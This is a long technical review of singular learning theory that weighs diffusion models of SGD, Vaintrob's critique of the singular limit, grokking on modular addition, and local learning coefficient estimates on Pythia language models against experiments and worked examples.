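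1. The local learning coefficient λ describes how much room there is among the low-loss weights, like the fractal dimension of the pores.

2. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly SGD spreads into that room. The volume it has visited after time t grows as t^(d_s/2).

3. A relation from the physics of porous media then gives the distance travelled as t^(1/d_w), with d_w = 2λ/d_s.

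4. At a length scale ξ, the diffusion coefficient is D = ξ^(2 − d_w), and the steady distribution of the weights is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ sets the strength of the gradient.

The result is the likelihood part of a tempered posterior with nβ = γ/D. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the temperature as measuring accessibility, since SGD cannot easily reach some weights that the posterior includes. Their experiments on several models and datasets support both the diffusion picture and the match with a tempered posterior.

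The derivation needs large batches, a bounded weight space, the same D in every direction, and a constant λ across the region. It also needs a steady state, which the 2026 conference version of *Almost Bayesian* qualifies with the added words "if it exists".

The role of λ is the hardest part of this argument to test. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that the exponential formula holds for any constant D, whether or not D depends on λ. Finding a tempered posterior around one solution would therefore not confirm the fractal part of the model. The temperature also depends on ξ, which the researcher chooses. With d_w = 4 and γ = 1, changing ξ from 10 to 20 raises nβ from 100 to 400.

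Slow movement is weak evidence too, because weights in an ordinary quadratic bowl also travel more slowly than √t once they reach its sides. The analogy with a fractal dimension is loose, since a fractal dimension measures how volume grows with distance, while λ measures how it grows with loss. For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, the fractal dimension is d and λ is d/2.

The theory is also local, in that it describes how SGD spreads within one region but not how often it ends up in each region. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) draws the same contrast between the posterior, which gathers around the most singular solutions, and SGD, which searches locally. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their result explains why Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and a Bayesian posterior favoured the same functions. But Mingard and colleagues stopped each run as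 soon as it fitted the training data, so their networks had little time to reach a steady state.

### Free energy and the time to a transition

If training behaves like a physical system, free energy might also predict how long a transition takes. Under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a similar rule for neural networks, in which the logarithm of the transition time depends linearly on the change in free energy. This tests SGD, and the free energies rely on the SGLD estimator.

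The first test used modular addition, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. Of 500 networks, 168 made this transition. Lakkapragada found the slope he expected in their transition times, but with a low R². He repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition and got the opposite slope, which reversed again when he changed how he detected transitions. He called that result inconclusive.

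Neither result is much of a test of an Arrhenius law, because the law depends on the height of the barrier and the experiment measured the free energy difference between the start and the end. Two transitions can have the same start and end but very different barriers. Lakkapragada lists a method for measuring the barrier itself as an open problem. He also counts a downward slope as support for the law, although the formula as written predicts that transition time rises with the free energy difference.

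### How the estimate grows with difficulty

Lakkapragada's other experiments test the estimator. He trained three kinds of model on problems of increasing difficulty and measured the LLC with SGLD.

The low-rank linear network came closest to the theory. It multiplied two matrices to map 100 inputs to 100 outputs through r hidden units, for which the theory predicts λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve included the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so the estimates had the right shape but were more than 10% too low. The pull toward the starting point could cause a shortfall of this size. With 500 data points and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.08 would contribute only about 87% of the ½ it should add to λ.

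A polynomial model of degree d is regular and has d + 1 coefficients, so λ should be (d + 1)/2, but Lakkapragada's estimates were lower. They fell further when he narrowed the input interval. He suggests that narrowing the interval makes the model singular, because different polynomials could agree on a short interval. Two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points, though, so the model stays regular however short the interval is.

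A better explanation is that the model is almost singular. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, x^10 is at most 0.001, so the data barely constrain its coefficient. With 500 data points and γ = 1, a perfect sampler would return an estimate of just over 1 for every degree from about 4 to 1,000, even though the true λ at degree 1,000 is about 500. The estimate reflects how many coefficients matter at this sample size, which is probably more useful for predicting performance than the λ in the theorems, but it is a different quantity.

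The last model was an autoencoder that compressed 100 inputs to r numbers and then reconstructed them, using ReLU layers of 128 units on either side. The inputs varied in only r directions. The estimated LLC rose almost linearly with r (R² = 0.998), and Lakkapragada could not explain why a nonlinear network gave such a simple result.

The sampler's settings may explain the straight line. With a step size of 10^(−5) and 2,000 steps, most directions would not have had time to settle, and the estimate would be roughly proportional to the total curvature of the loss. Total curvature depends on the size of the inputs, whose variance grows in proportion to r if each direction contributes equally. The straight line could then appear whatever the true λ was. Running the chains ten times longer would test this, because an estimate from unsettled chains would keep rising.

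## Do the predictions hold at realistic data sizes and parameter counts?

Singular learning theory describes a fixed network as the number of data points goes to infinity, but large networks often have more weights than data points. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a LessWrong post, Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) argues that such networks never come near the theory's limit. He thinks its predictions fail even as rough approximations for a network that learns modular addition and for the factorisation of a matrix whose singular values shrink gradually. His general argument is sound, but neither example yet shows as much as he claims.

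### Why the limit may be out of reach

Vaintrob accepts the theorems showing that, for any fixed network, the free energy formula becomes accurate once n is large enough. But he objects that the necessary n may be absurdly large, because in the worst case it grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

The almost singular one-weight model shows how this could happen. Its loss, w⁴ + δw², switches from singular to regular behaviour around n = 1/δ². If a network with 50 weights contained a δ of 2^(−50), the switch would come at about n = 10^30.

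The worst case may not be typical. The value for the narrow linear network with 1,010 weights was within about 1% of its λ at n = 1,000, so having many weights doesn't by itself keep a network far from the limit.

Vaintrob also argues that exact singularities are fragile. The learning coefficient λ depends on the exact loss at infinite n, and almost any very slight change to a loss with a singular minimum turns that minimum into an ordinary bowl, except along directions that the network's symmetries keep flat. Small differences between the idealised loss and the true one are hard to avoid in practice, since sigmoid units can only approximate a polynomial and computers round their numbers. Strictly speaking, the theory then predicts nearly the same λ as for a regular model.

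The effect of the symmetries depends on the network. In the linear network with ten layers of width 1,000, the symmetries alone reduce λ from 5 million to 500,000, and a target of rank zero then reduces it only to 275,000. Vaintrob considers the effect small, which is more plausible for networks with nonlinear hidden units because they have far fewer continuous symmetries.

Mathematical models often work long before any proof guarantees that they will, so he doesn't rely on these points. Instead, he asks for which problems, and at which n, some singular loss approximates the true one well enough to predict the free energy. He thinks researchers already have enough solvable examples to start answering this empirical question.

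### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 53, for example, 50 + 10 gives 7. The network trains on some of the p² possible sums and has to predict the rest.

Networks often memorise the training sums long before they suddenly improve on the rest, a delay called grokking. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* documents a typical run, in which a one-layer transformer trained on half of the 2,809 sums for p = 53. It got more than 99% of the training sums right by epoch 93 but did not reach 90% on the rest until epoch 1,637.

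Researchers have worked out how trained networks solve modular addition. Each hidden unit's input weights follow a cosine wave as the input number increases, and the network combines waves of several frequencies to find the answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that multilayer perceptrons and transformers all implement the same abstract algorithm, so findings about one architecture may carry over to others.

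For p = 53, a network with 1,024 hidden units has 162,816 weights (106 incoming and 53 outgoing per unit), but there are only 2,809 different examples. So n can go to infinity only if the examples repeat with fresh noise.

### A solution with independent units

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analysed the posterior of a wide network with a mean-field approximation. This is a method from physics in which each unit responds only to the average effect of all the others. Their networks have N hidden units, Gaussian priors on the weights and label noise of variance σ². The derivation has four steps:

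1. Integrate out the outgoing weights. What remains is a Gaussian process whose covariance Q depends on the incoming weights.

2. Replace Q with its average. In a wide network with small outgoing weights, Q is a sum of many small contributions and hardly fluctuates.

3. Find the distribution of one unit. Let t be the remaining error on each data point, divided by σ². The incoming weights w of a unit then have a density proportional to exp(−S(w)), with

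   S(w) = −log prior(w) − (σ_a²/2N) (Σ t(x) φ(w·x))²

Here φ is the activation function, σ_a²/N is the prior variance of an outgoing weight, and the sum runs over the data. The second term makes a unit more probable if its response matches the remaining error.

4. Make the answer consistent. The distribution of the units determines the average output, which determines the remaining error, which determines the distribution of the units. The solution is the point at which these agree.

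Every unit is then an independent draw from the same distribution.

For modular addition, the hidden units square their input. The task's symmetries let one describe the remaining error with a single number, the fraction of the target that the network has not learnt, and treat each wave frequency separately. For each frequency, S always has a minimum at zero amplitude. When the reward for reducing the error is strong enough, S also has a minimum where the unit's weights form a wave.

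This gives three phases. In the first, every unit fluctuates around zero, much as in an infinitely wide network. In the second, some units form waves while others stay near zero. As more units form waves, the error falls, which reduces the benefit of forming more, so the two kinds of unit coexist over a range of conditions. In the third, nearly every unit forms a wave. More data, less noise or a narrower network can each move the posterior from one phase to the next.

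Rubin and colleagues solved these equations numerically for N = 1,000 and p = 401. As they lowered the noise, the mixed phase began at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ended at about 0.175. Over this range, the fraction of the target not yet learnt fell from 1 to about 0.7.

### How well the solution has been tested

The simulations by Rubin and colleagues test a target that is a linear function of one direction in the input plus a smaller cubic term in the same direction. They don't test modular addition, although Vaintrob writes that experiments confirm the predictions there. On that task, Rubin and colleagues note that their waves are consistent with those in earlier trained networks, which is a weaker check.

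The theory's predictions match experiments well on the cubic task. The experiments used ensembles of 200 networks, trained with Langevin dynamics for long enough to approach the posterior, and measured how closely each unit's weights lined up with the target direction. The theory puts the first transition where n²σ_a²/(dNσ⁴) reaches about 30. For the basic network, with 700 units, d = 150 inputs and 3,000 data points, this happens at σ² = 0.18. The trained networks began to learn the cubic term at about that noise level, and the transition became sharper as the network and dataset grew together. The remaining disagreement was largest near the transition, as expected at finite size.

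This network has about 35 weights per data point, which is well outside the conditions that singular learning theory assumes. The Gaussian process limit is also wrong for this network. Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 data points to learn the cubic term.

Apart from the mean-field step, the solution relies on large input dimensions, so that the distribution of a unit is concentrated around the minima of S. It also replaces sums over the data with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. For modular addition, the network is therefore trained on the whole addition table, and "grokking" refers to a sudden improvement as the noise falls rather than a delayed improvement during training. The solution also uses an artificial sixth-power penalty on the weights to keep the frequencies separate.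 The paper reports similar results for a more natural penalty, under a further approximation.

They did check the delay itself on the cubic task. With 600 data points, narrowing the network from 2,800 units to 700 produced the new minima, and the test error of the narrowest networks dropped sharply late in training.

### From independent units to the free energy

If the N units of a network are independent draws from one distribution, the complexity term in the free energy is about N times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a unit's posterior distribution from its prior. For example, suppose a unit has a prior probability of e^(−5) of forming a useful wave, and 30% of units do so under the posterior. The divergence is then 0.3 log(0.3/e^(−5)) + 0.7 log(0.7/(1 − e^(−5))), or about 0.89 per unit. For a network with 1,000 units, the complexity term is about 890.

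Vaintrob infers that the free energy of the modular addition network behaves in this way, with a fixed number of degrees of freedom per unit. In singular learning theory, λ is always rational because it equals (h + 1)/(2k) for some whole numbers h and k. The coefficient in the mean-field solution is an integral over the distribution of the units, so it need not be rational, and it doesn't come from the neighbourhood of any one singular solution.

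Rubin and colleagues don't calculate a free energy or a learning coefficient, so this step is Vaintrob's own. It follows naturally if the units are independent, as they are here. But an irrational coefficient would be poor evidence against the theory, because values measured at finite n are generally irrational. For example, the product network abx has λ = ½, but its exact posterior gives 0.378 at n = 1,000.

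Growth in proportion to N would not distinguish the two theories either, because λ also grows this way if every unit adds the same number of constrained directions. They should differ when n or the noise changes. In the singular limit the measured λ levels off, whereas in the mixed phase it would probably keep changing as more units form waves. Vaintrob adds that an idealised version of the mean-field solution holds for any n below some exponential function of N. In that case the singular limit would exist but would never matter for a wide network.

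### Measured learning coefficients

Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery had already estimated the LLC on this task in 2023 by running the SGLD estimator on fully trained networks. For each architecture, the estimate rose almost exactly linearly with p. The slope was about 8, twice the slope of 4 they had calculated for a network using a single frequency. For networks that had to memorise a random table instead, the estimate rose roughly as p².

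The number of frequencies hardly affected the estimates. At p = 53, training runs used between four and seven frequencies, but their estimates were within about 10% of each other.

In the strongest form of his later criticism, Vaintrob claims that the singular predictions fail "to first order", meaning that they get λ wrong by more than a constant factor. His own measurements are hard to reconcile with that claim, because they depend on p as predicted and differ from the predicted values only by a constant factor. They don't show that singularities cause this dependence, though, because a memorising network has to store about p² facts, and any reasonable measure of complexity should reflect that.

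*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Ben Cullen and colleagues, derives a formula for λ in networks whose K hidden units square their input. Each unit has 3p weights. Doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing ones by four changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 directions that matter. If the effects of different units never cancel, then

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

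For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives λ = 80,896, compared with 81,408 for a regular model of the same size. This illustrates Vaintrob's point about symmetries, which reduce λ by less than 1% at a typical solution.

The formula cannot apply to this network on the data that Cullen and colleagues used. They trained on 40% of the table, or about 1,123 sums with 53 outputs each, so the loss is a sum of about 59,500 squared errors. At a perfect fit, the loss can curve in at most that many directions. If the solutions form a smooth surface, as the formula assumes, λ is at most half that number, or about 29,800. Training on the complete table would raise the limit only to about 74,400. The formula counts the ways of changing a quadratic function of arbitrary inputs, but modular addition uses only p² particular inputs.

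The formulas also put the two kinds of solution in the wrong order. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. But their formula for memorisation gives at most ½pK, or 27,136 here, which is always less than the ½K(3p − 1) for generalisation. The two values aren't really comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the incoming weights, two-thirds of the total, as frozen. A generalising network could also have a lower λ than the formula gives if it effectively used fewer units.

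The measurements support their account better than the formulas do. Averaged over 100 training runs, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as the network began to generalise, although the estimator used only the training data. The final estimate was linear in both p and K.

Cullen and colleagues interpret their LLC estimates only up to an unknown scale, which is sensible given their sampler settings. They used nβ = 30, γ = 5 and a step size of 10^(−4), and averaged over 600 steps after discarding 100. By the formula for a single direction, a direction with curvature 1 would contribute about 60% of the ½ it should add to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.1 only about 10%. The estimate therefore depends on curvature as well as on λ. But curvature cannot explain all of the change in the estimate, because the total curvature began to rise after the network had generalised, while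 the LLC estimate kept falling.

How the estimate depends on width remains unclear. Based on either Vaintrob's picture of independent units or the singular formula, one would expect it to grow linearly with K. In Vaintrob's measurements with Panickssery, however, it rose only slightly as the networks became larger. The two projects used different activation functions and sampler settings, and either could explain the difference.

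### A matrix with no gap

Vaintrob's other example, which he considers particularly damaging, comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA). One version of LoRA replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Vaintrob simplifies this to learning two matrices whose product approximates a fixed matrix W. The Bayesian answer then depends only on the singular values of W, which are the factors by which W stretches space along its principal directions.

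If W has exactly low rank, some of its singular values are zero and the known formula for linear networks gives λ. The formula becomes useful once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value, so the nonzero singular values must be clearly separated from zero.

Matrices from trained networks don't seem to have such a gap. Vaintrob cites evidence that most of their singular values roughly follow a power law, s_i = i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. As a rough rule, a singular value becomes detectable once ns² exceeds 1. With α = 0.4 and 1,000 values, about 18 are detectable at n = 10, 316 at n = 100 and nearly all by n = 250. At every n in this range, there are values close to the threshold on both sides.

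Setting the small singular values to zero would also change W a great deal, because the 982 that are invisible at n = 10 make up about 71% of the sum of squares of all the singular values.

The threshold is probably too low for a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, because random errors in a million entries add up. A singular value would stand out from these errors only when ns² reaches about 1,000, so all the sample sizes should be about 1,000 times larger, but there would still be no gap.

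A simpler problem with an exact answer shows the effect of a missing gap. It has 1,000 independent weights, and weight i has the almost singular loss w⁴ + s_i w², with s_i = i^(−0.4). Each weight contributes about ¼ to the measured λ when there is too little data to detect its quadratic term, and about ½ once there is enough. The last column of the table gives the scaled excess loss nE[K] under the averaged loss.

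| n | Visible values | λ if the others were zero | Exact nE[K] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 254 | 297 |
| 100 | 316 | 329 | 363 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 447 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 491 |

The exact value never levels off between n = 10 and n = 1,000, so no one singular model describes the whole range. With a new cutoff at each n, the singular prediction is within 15% of the exact value at the four sizes in the table. The error is larger at some sizes in between, such as n = 250, where nearly all the values have just become visible and the prediction is about 25% too high. In this problem the theory works as a rough approximation if λ is allowed to vary with n.

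Vaintrob makes a much stronger claim about the matrix problem, that no cutoff works and the singular prediction has the wrong power law in n. He doesn't show the calculation in the post, but planned to publish it later. The simplified problem can't refute his claim, because its weights don't interact the way singular values do.

Whether he is right may depend on the prior. With a wide prior, singular values too small to detect yet still add to the complexity penalty. For two square factors of width 1,000, λ is 375,000 if every singular value is zero and 500,000 if none is, so any choice of cutoff gives λ to within about a third. If the prior instead keeps the factors close to zero, an undetectable singular value adds almost nothing to the penalty. The total penalty would then grow with the number of detectable values, which is a power of n, so no multiple of log n would match it.

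Vaintrob mentions two other reasons the theory might still hold. The singular values that depart from the power law might contribute most of the free energy, or factorising a fixed matrix might be a poor model of how networks learn.

### Reading λ at one scale

One can reply to Vaintrob's argument about fragile singularities that an almost singular loss behaves like a singular one over a wide range of n, as the one-weight model does while n is well below 1/δ². This reply works well if the small terms in the loss are all much smaller than the large ones. It is less convincing if the sizes of the terms follow a power law, because then there is no clear gap between small and large terms.

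A more modest reply treats the estimate as an effective value at one scale. The scaled excess loss is well defined for any posterior, singular or not. When computed with the averaged loss, it equals the slope of the free energy against log n at that n. In the table, 363 correctly describes the network at n = 100, although λ is 500.

An estimate read this way can't be used to extrapolate to other values of n. A constant slope of 363 from n = 100 to n = 10,000 would raise the free energy by about 1,670 units, but it actually rises by about 2,030. Formulas for λ from algebraic geometry are also much less useful, because they describe a limit that the measurement may not have reached.

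Vaintrob would accept most of this. He praises the experiments of Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to neural networks, and thinks its measurements are informative whether or not singularities explain them. He would rather describe them in physics terms, such as "heat capacity" for the LLC estimate. He also hopes singularities will turn out to govern learning in some smaller set of variables other than the weights.

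Researchers still disagree about whether estimates on realistic networks level off as n or β increases. Vaintrob believes they don't, at least in the cases people care about. The grokking experiments of Cullen and colleagues can't settle this because they used only one value of nβ. Repeating them at nβ = 3 and nβ = 300, with chains long enough to converge, would show whether the estimate levels off or keeps rising, as it does in the table.

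## What do local posterior measurements on language models show?

Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient λ of a pretrained language model by running the SGLD estimator around a trained checkpoint and recording how far the loss rises. The estimator did well on deep linear networks, but for a language model researchers know neither the true λ nor the posterior, so they cannot check the estimate directly. Instead, they check whether it is stable when they change the sampler's settings and whether it correlates with something else they can measure.

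Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training.

### Compression and the LLC estimate

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested whether Pythia models with higher LLC estimates are harder to compress. They started from a theorem about two-part codes, in which a sender first describes one of the model's distributions and then uses it to encode n data points. If the model can represent the true distribution, some two-part code exceeds the ideal length only by the complexity penalty from the free energy formula, up to a constant-order term. A smaller λ therefore allows a shorter code.

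A less formal argument extends this to rounding the weights. If d weights lie on a grid with spacing h, each cell has volume proportional to h^d. The cell should be no larger than the region where the excess loss is below ε. By the volume law, each weight then needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

In the main experiment, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid, a form of compression called quantization. They looked for the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original value. They tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights.

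| Method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantization, range chosen to minimise the loss | Intervals needed rose linearly, with R² of at least 0.98 once some checkpoints were left out |
| Quantization, range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but poorer linear fits |
| Low-rank factorisation | Higher estimates mostly meant less compression, but the 6.9-billion-weight model levelled off late in training |
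| Noise in proportion to each weight | Higher estimates mostly meant less tolerance |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

The quantization result is strong but not specific to the LLC. The LLC estimate rose with training for most of the models, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step instead gives similar curves. Any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate well with compressibility. A more convincing test would compare models trained for equally long but with different LLC estimates.

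The formula for the number of bits also explains less than the fits suggest. In the formula, the logarithm of the number of intervals is linear in λ, but the fits treat the number itself as linear in λ. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, even for a regular model, while the coarsest grid in the experiment uses two bits. The formula omits constants that matter at this tolerance, so it supports the direction of the relationship but not its size.

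The sampler's settings are also a problem. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and obtained estimates in the hundreds. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' loss was on average 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's. That is more than six times the rise they allowed when compressing models. The samples therefore came mostly from models that had lost much of their ability to predict text.

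### A circuit found without the estimator

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. Its 144 components are 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately.

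The task was to close nested brackets. In a string such as `( [ ]`, the next closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. With four kinds of bracket, the final model's top prediction was the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

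Ji and colleagues then identified the components that perform this task by removing components one at a time and tracing the effects, without measuring the loss landscape. They found a circuit of 26 components in five stages, which encode the current token, track the open brackets, read off the type needed, turn it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. To check the second stage, they removed the part of the signal that represents the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed near 60% when they removed random parts of the same size.

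### How far the chains move

Ji and colleagues counted a sample as local only if the model's behaviour had changed by less than set limits. Among other conditions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the checkpoint's predictions could be at most 0.02 nats. They ran SGLD on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each, with two chains per case.

| Settings | Movement, relative to typical weight size | Chains within the limits | KL divergence (nats) |
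|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, step size 10^(−5) | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
| Standard, step size 10^(−4) | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
| Ji and colleagues' own earlier sweep | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 |
| Very strong pull | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

The movement and divergence are medians at the end of the chains. The standard settings, a pull of γ = 100 and nβ = 636, come from the software library most closely associated with the estimator.

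A singular posterior extends far along its flat directions, so large movements alone don't indicate a problem. But the predictions changed too. In the earlier sweep, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, about the loss from guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens. With the loss gradient switched off, so that only noise and the pull moved the weights, it rose to 11.6, so the gradient had some influence but not enough to keep the model working.

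At the standard settings, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although λ cannot be negative. This probably depends on the task. Pythia trained on general text, so its loss on brackets can still fall, and the chains partly fine-tuned the model. Urdshals and colleagues measured the loss on the text Pythia had trained on, where such fine-tuning should happen less. They also used a sampler similar to RMSPropSGLD, with settings that Ji and colleagues did not test. However, Urdshals and colleagues' pull of γ = 300 would eventually let a weight in a flat direction move by about 0.06, which is a few times the typical weight size in Pythia-1B.

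A stronger pull keeps the chain local, but Ji and colleagues needed γ ≈ 700,000 to hold weights within about 5% of their typical size. At that strength, the loss has almost no effect on where the chain goes, and the samples come from the Gaussian prior that the pull represents.

Raising the inverse temperature along with the pull would restore the influence of the loss, and the theory requires it. In the singular limit, a posterior has an average excess loss of λ/τ, where τ is Ji and colleagues' notation for nβ. At τ = 636, even a perfect sampler would have an average excess loss above 0.02 for any component with λ above 13. A component with λ = 1,000 would need τ of at least 50,000 to keep that average at or below 0.02.

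### What ordinary curvature predicts

Ji and colleagues also calculated what the estimator should return for an exactly quadratic loss. They changed one component at a time and used the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions as the loss K, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum. They measured each weight in units of the typical weight size in its matrix. In these units, the pull is a Gaussian prior with standard deviation r, called the radius.

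Take a single direction u with curvature μ, so that K = μu²/2. The tempered posterior is proportional to

exp(−τμu²/2 − u²/(2r²))

This is a Gaussian with variance r²/(1 + τr²μ). The average of K is μ/2 times the variance, and the estimate is τ times that average. In a quadratic loss, the directions given by the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix are independent, so their contributions add up:

estimate = ½ Σ τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ)

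The sum runs over all the eigenvalues μ of the component's Fisher matrix. Each term matches the earlier single-direction formula for SGLD, except that it lacks the factors for step size and run length. A direction contributes almost ½ if its μ is much larger than 1/(τr²), and about ½τr²μ if its μ is much smaller. For τr² = 1,000, for example, a direction with μ = 0.1 contributes 0.495, one with μ = 0.001 contributes 0.25 and one with μ = 0.00001 contributes 0.005.

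At low τ, nearly every direction is in the second group, and the estimate is τr²/2 times the Fisher trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues), so it measures total curvature. At high τ, it comes closer to counting the directions that the data constrain, which is what λ does in the simplest singular models.

The formula suggests an ordinary explanation for the compression results. Rounding weights to a grid with spacing Δ adds errors with a variance of about Δ²/12, which raises a quadratic loss by about Δ²/24 times its total curvature. Keeping this increase below a fixed limit requires a number of grid intervals proportional to the square root of the total curvature. If the LLC estimate is proportional to total curvature, the number of intervals should grow as the square root of the estimate. When the estimate varies by a factor of four, a straight line fits a square-root curve with an R² of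 about 0.99, so the fits do not distinguish a linear relationship from a square-root one. This is only a possible explanation, because the loss was not close to quadratic over the distances involved, but it requires no singularities beyond ordinary flat directions.

### Looking for anything beyond curvature

Ji and colleagues computed the estimate twice, once with the real loss and once with its quadratic approximation, to find what the quadratic formula leaves out. The difference is the part of the estimate that is not due to curvature. For a small radius, it is about τr⁴B, where B is the average fourth-order term of the loss in random directions. Third-order terms cancel because the prior gives equal weight to u and −u.

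A direction in which the loss is u⁴ contributes ¼ to λ but nothing to the quadratic formula, because it has no curvature. With r = 0.05, an exact posterior would give 0.08 for this direction at τ = 10,000, 0.17 at τ = 100,000 and 0.22 at τ = 1,000,000. Distinguishing a contribution to λ from a small correction therefore requires a high inverse temperature.

Ji and colleagues sampled the posteriors of seven components at six checkpoints, with τ from 100 to 1,000,000, using full-batch gradients and a Metropolis test. At r = 0.05 the two estimates differed by less than 1.2% in every case. The difference grew at larger radii, reaching 30–60% for MLPs at r = 0.4, but there the samples exceeded the limits on changes in behaviour.

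The agreement at r = 0.05 is weak evidence about λ. At the two smaller radii, the posterior was still almost identical to the prior wherever the chains passed their convergence checks, so the test compared average losses under random noise. Overall, 405 of the 630 pairs of runs passed the checks, which included R-hat, but many chains failed at τ = 100,000 and above. The steepest directions forced the sampler to take small steps, so it explored the flatter directions very slowly.

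A small difference at low τ is compatible with very different values of λ. One attention head in the first layer has B = 0.038 at the final checkpoint. This could come from a single direction with loss 0.013u⁴, which would add ¼ to λ, or from about 12,700 directions with loss 0.000001u⁴ each, which would together add about 3,200.

Ji and colleagues reached higher temperatures by drawing exact samples from the Gaussian posterior of the quadratic loss and computing a first-order correction for the rest of the loss. At r = 0.0125 and τ = 64 million, the correction was typically 0.032% of the estimate. This is better evidence that fourth-order terms hardly affect the estimate close to the checkpoint. The calculation assumes that the correction is small, which held comfortably in 70% of cases at that temperature. The 12,700 very flat directions would still go unnoticed, because they would add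 only about 0.04%.

### No sign of levelling off

The quadratic formula depends only on the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, so Ji and colleagues could evaluate it at any τ without a sampler. An attention head has about 2.1 million weights, which makes its Fisher matrix too large to write out in full. For every component at every checkpoint, they estimated the distribution of the eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by the matrix.

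The estimate kept rising as τr² increased. For a head with half the Fisher trace equal to 0.05, a typical value at the final checkpoint, the median results imply estimates of roughly 140, 540 and 2,150 at τr² = 10^4, 10^5 and 10^6, so each tenfold increase multiplied the estimate by about four. Each further tenfold increase, up to 10^8, multiplied it by more than six. If the estimate had reached λ, a tenfold increase would have left it nearly unchanged.

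The eigenvalues have no gap between large and small, so every increase in τ adds more directions to the count and the estimate keeps rising. This resembles Vaintrob's example of a matrix whose singular values shrink gradually, and supports his expectation that estimates on realistic networks do not level off. The rise must stop eventually, because the count for a head cannot exceed half the number of its weights, or about a million. The evidence also covers only one model, one task and one component at a time.

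### Do the estimates follow the circuit?

Ji and colleagues next asked whether a component's curvature changes when its role in the computation changes. They measured that role by setting the component's output to zero and recording the resulting KL divergence in the predictions. For each component, they ranked the changes in curvature and in role between neighbouring checkpoints, removed the part predictable from the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and correlated the remainders.

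The correlation between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its causal effect had a median of 0.51 and was positive for 97% of components. Most of this correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect of all components, the correlation was 0.50. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. So the Fisher trace indicates when causal effects are changing across the model, but gives much less information about which component is responsible.

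The high-τ count, which comes closer to λ, was more specific to each component but did not track the circuit. The median correlation between its changes and causal effect was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by strengthening its effect along directions that the data already constrain. This raises the curvature without adding directions to the count. Similarly, in a model with one weight θ and output sθ, λ is ½ for any nonzero s, while the effect of removing the weight grows as s².

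Across components at the final checkpoint, a sampled LLC estimate at τ = 1,000 and r = 0.1 had a rank correlation of 0.64 with causal effect on the artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Its rank correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997, so at this temperature it in practice measured total curvature.

The results also depended on the units used for the weights. The two correlations with causal effect rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the prior had the same width for every weight instead of a width scaled to each matrix. The true LLC does not depend on these units, so this is further evidence that the estimates had not reached it.

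### Relative changes and useful measurements

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties. They call values in the hundreds unrealistic for networks with up to billions of weights, and say that the role of the temperature is not fully understood. They therefore compare checkpoints of a single model with the same sampler settings, hypothesizing that the bias does not distort differences between training steps. They published before Ji and colleagues measured how far the chains move, so they do not address that result.

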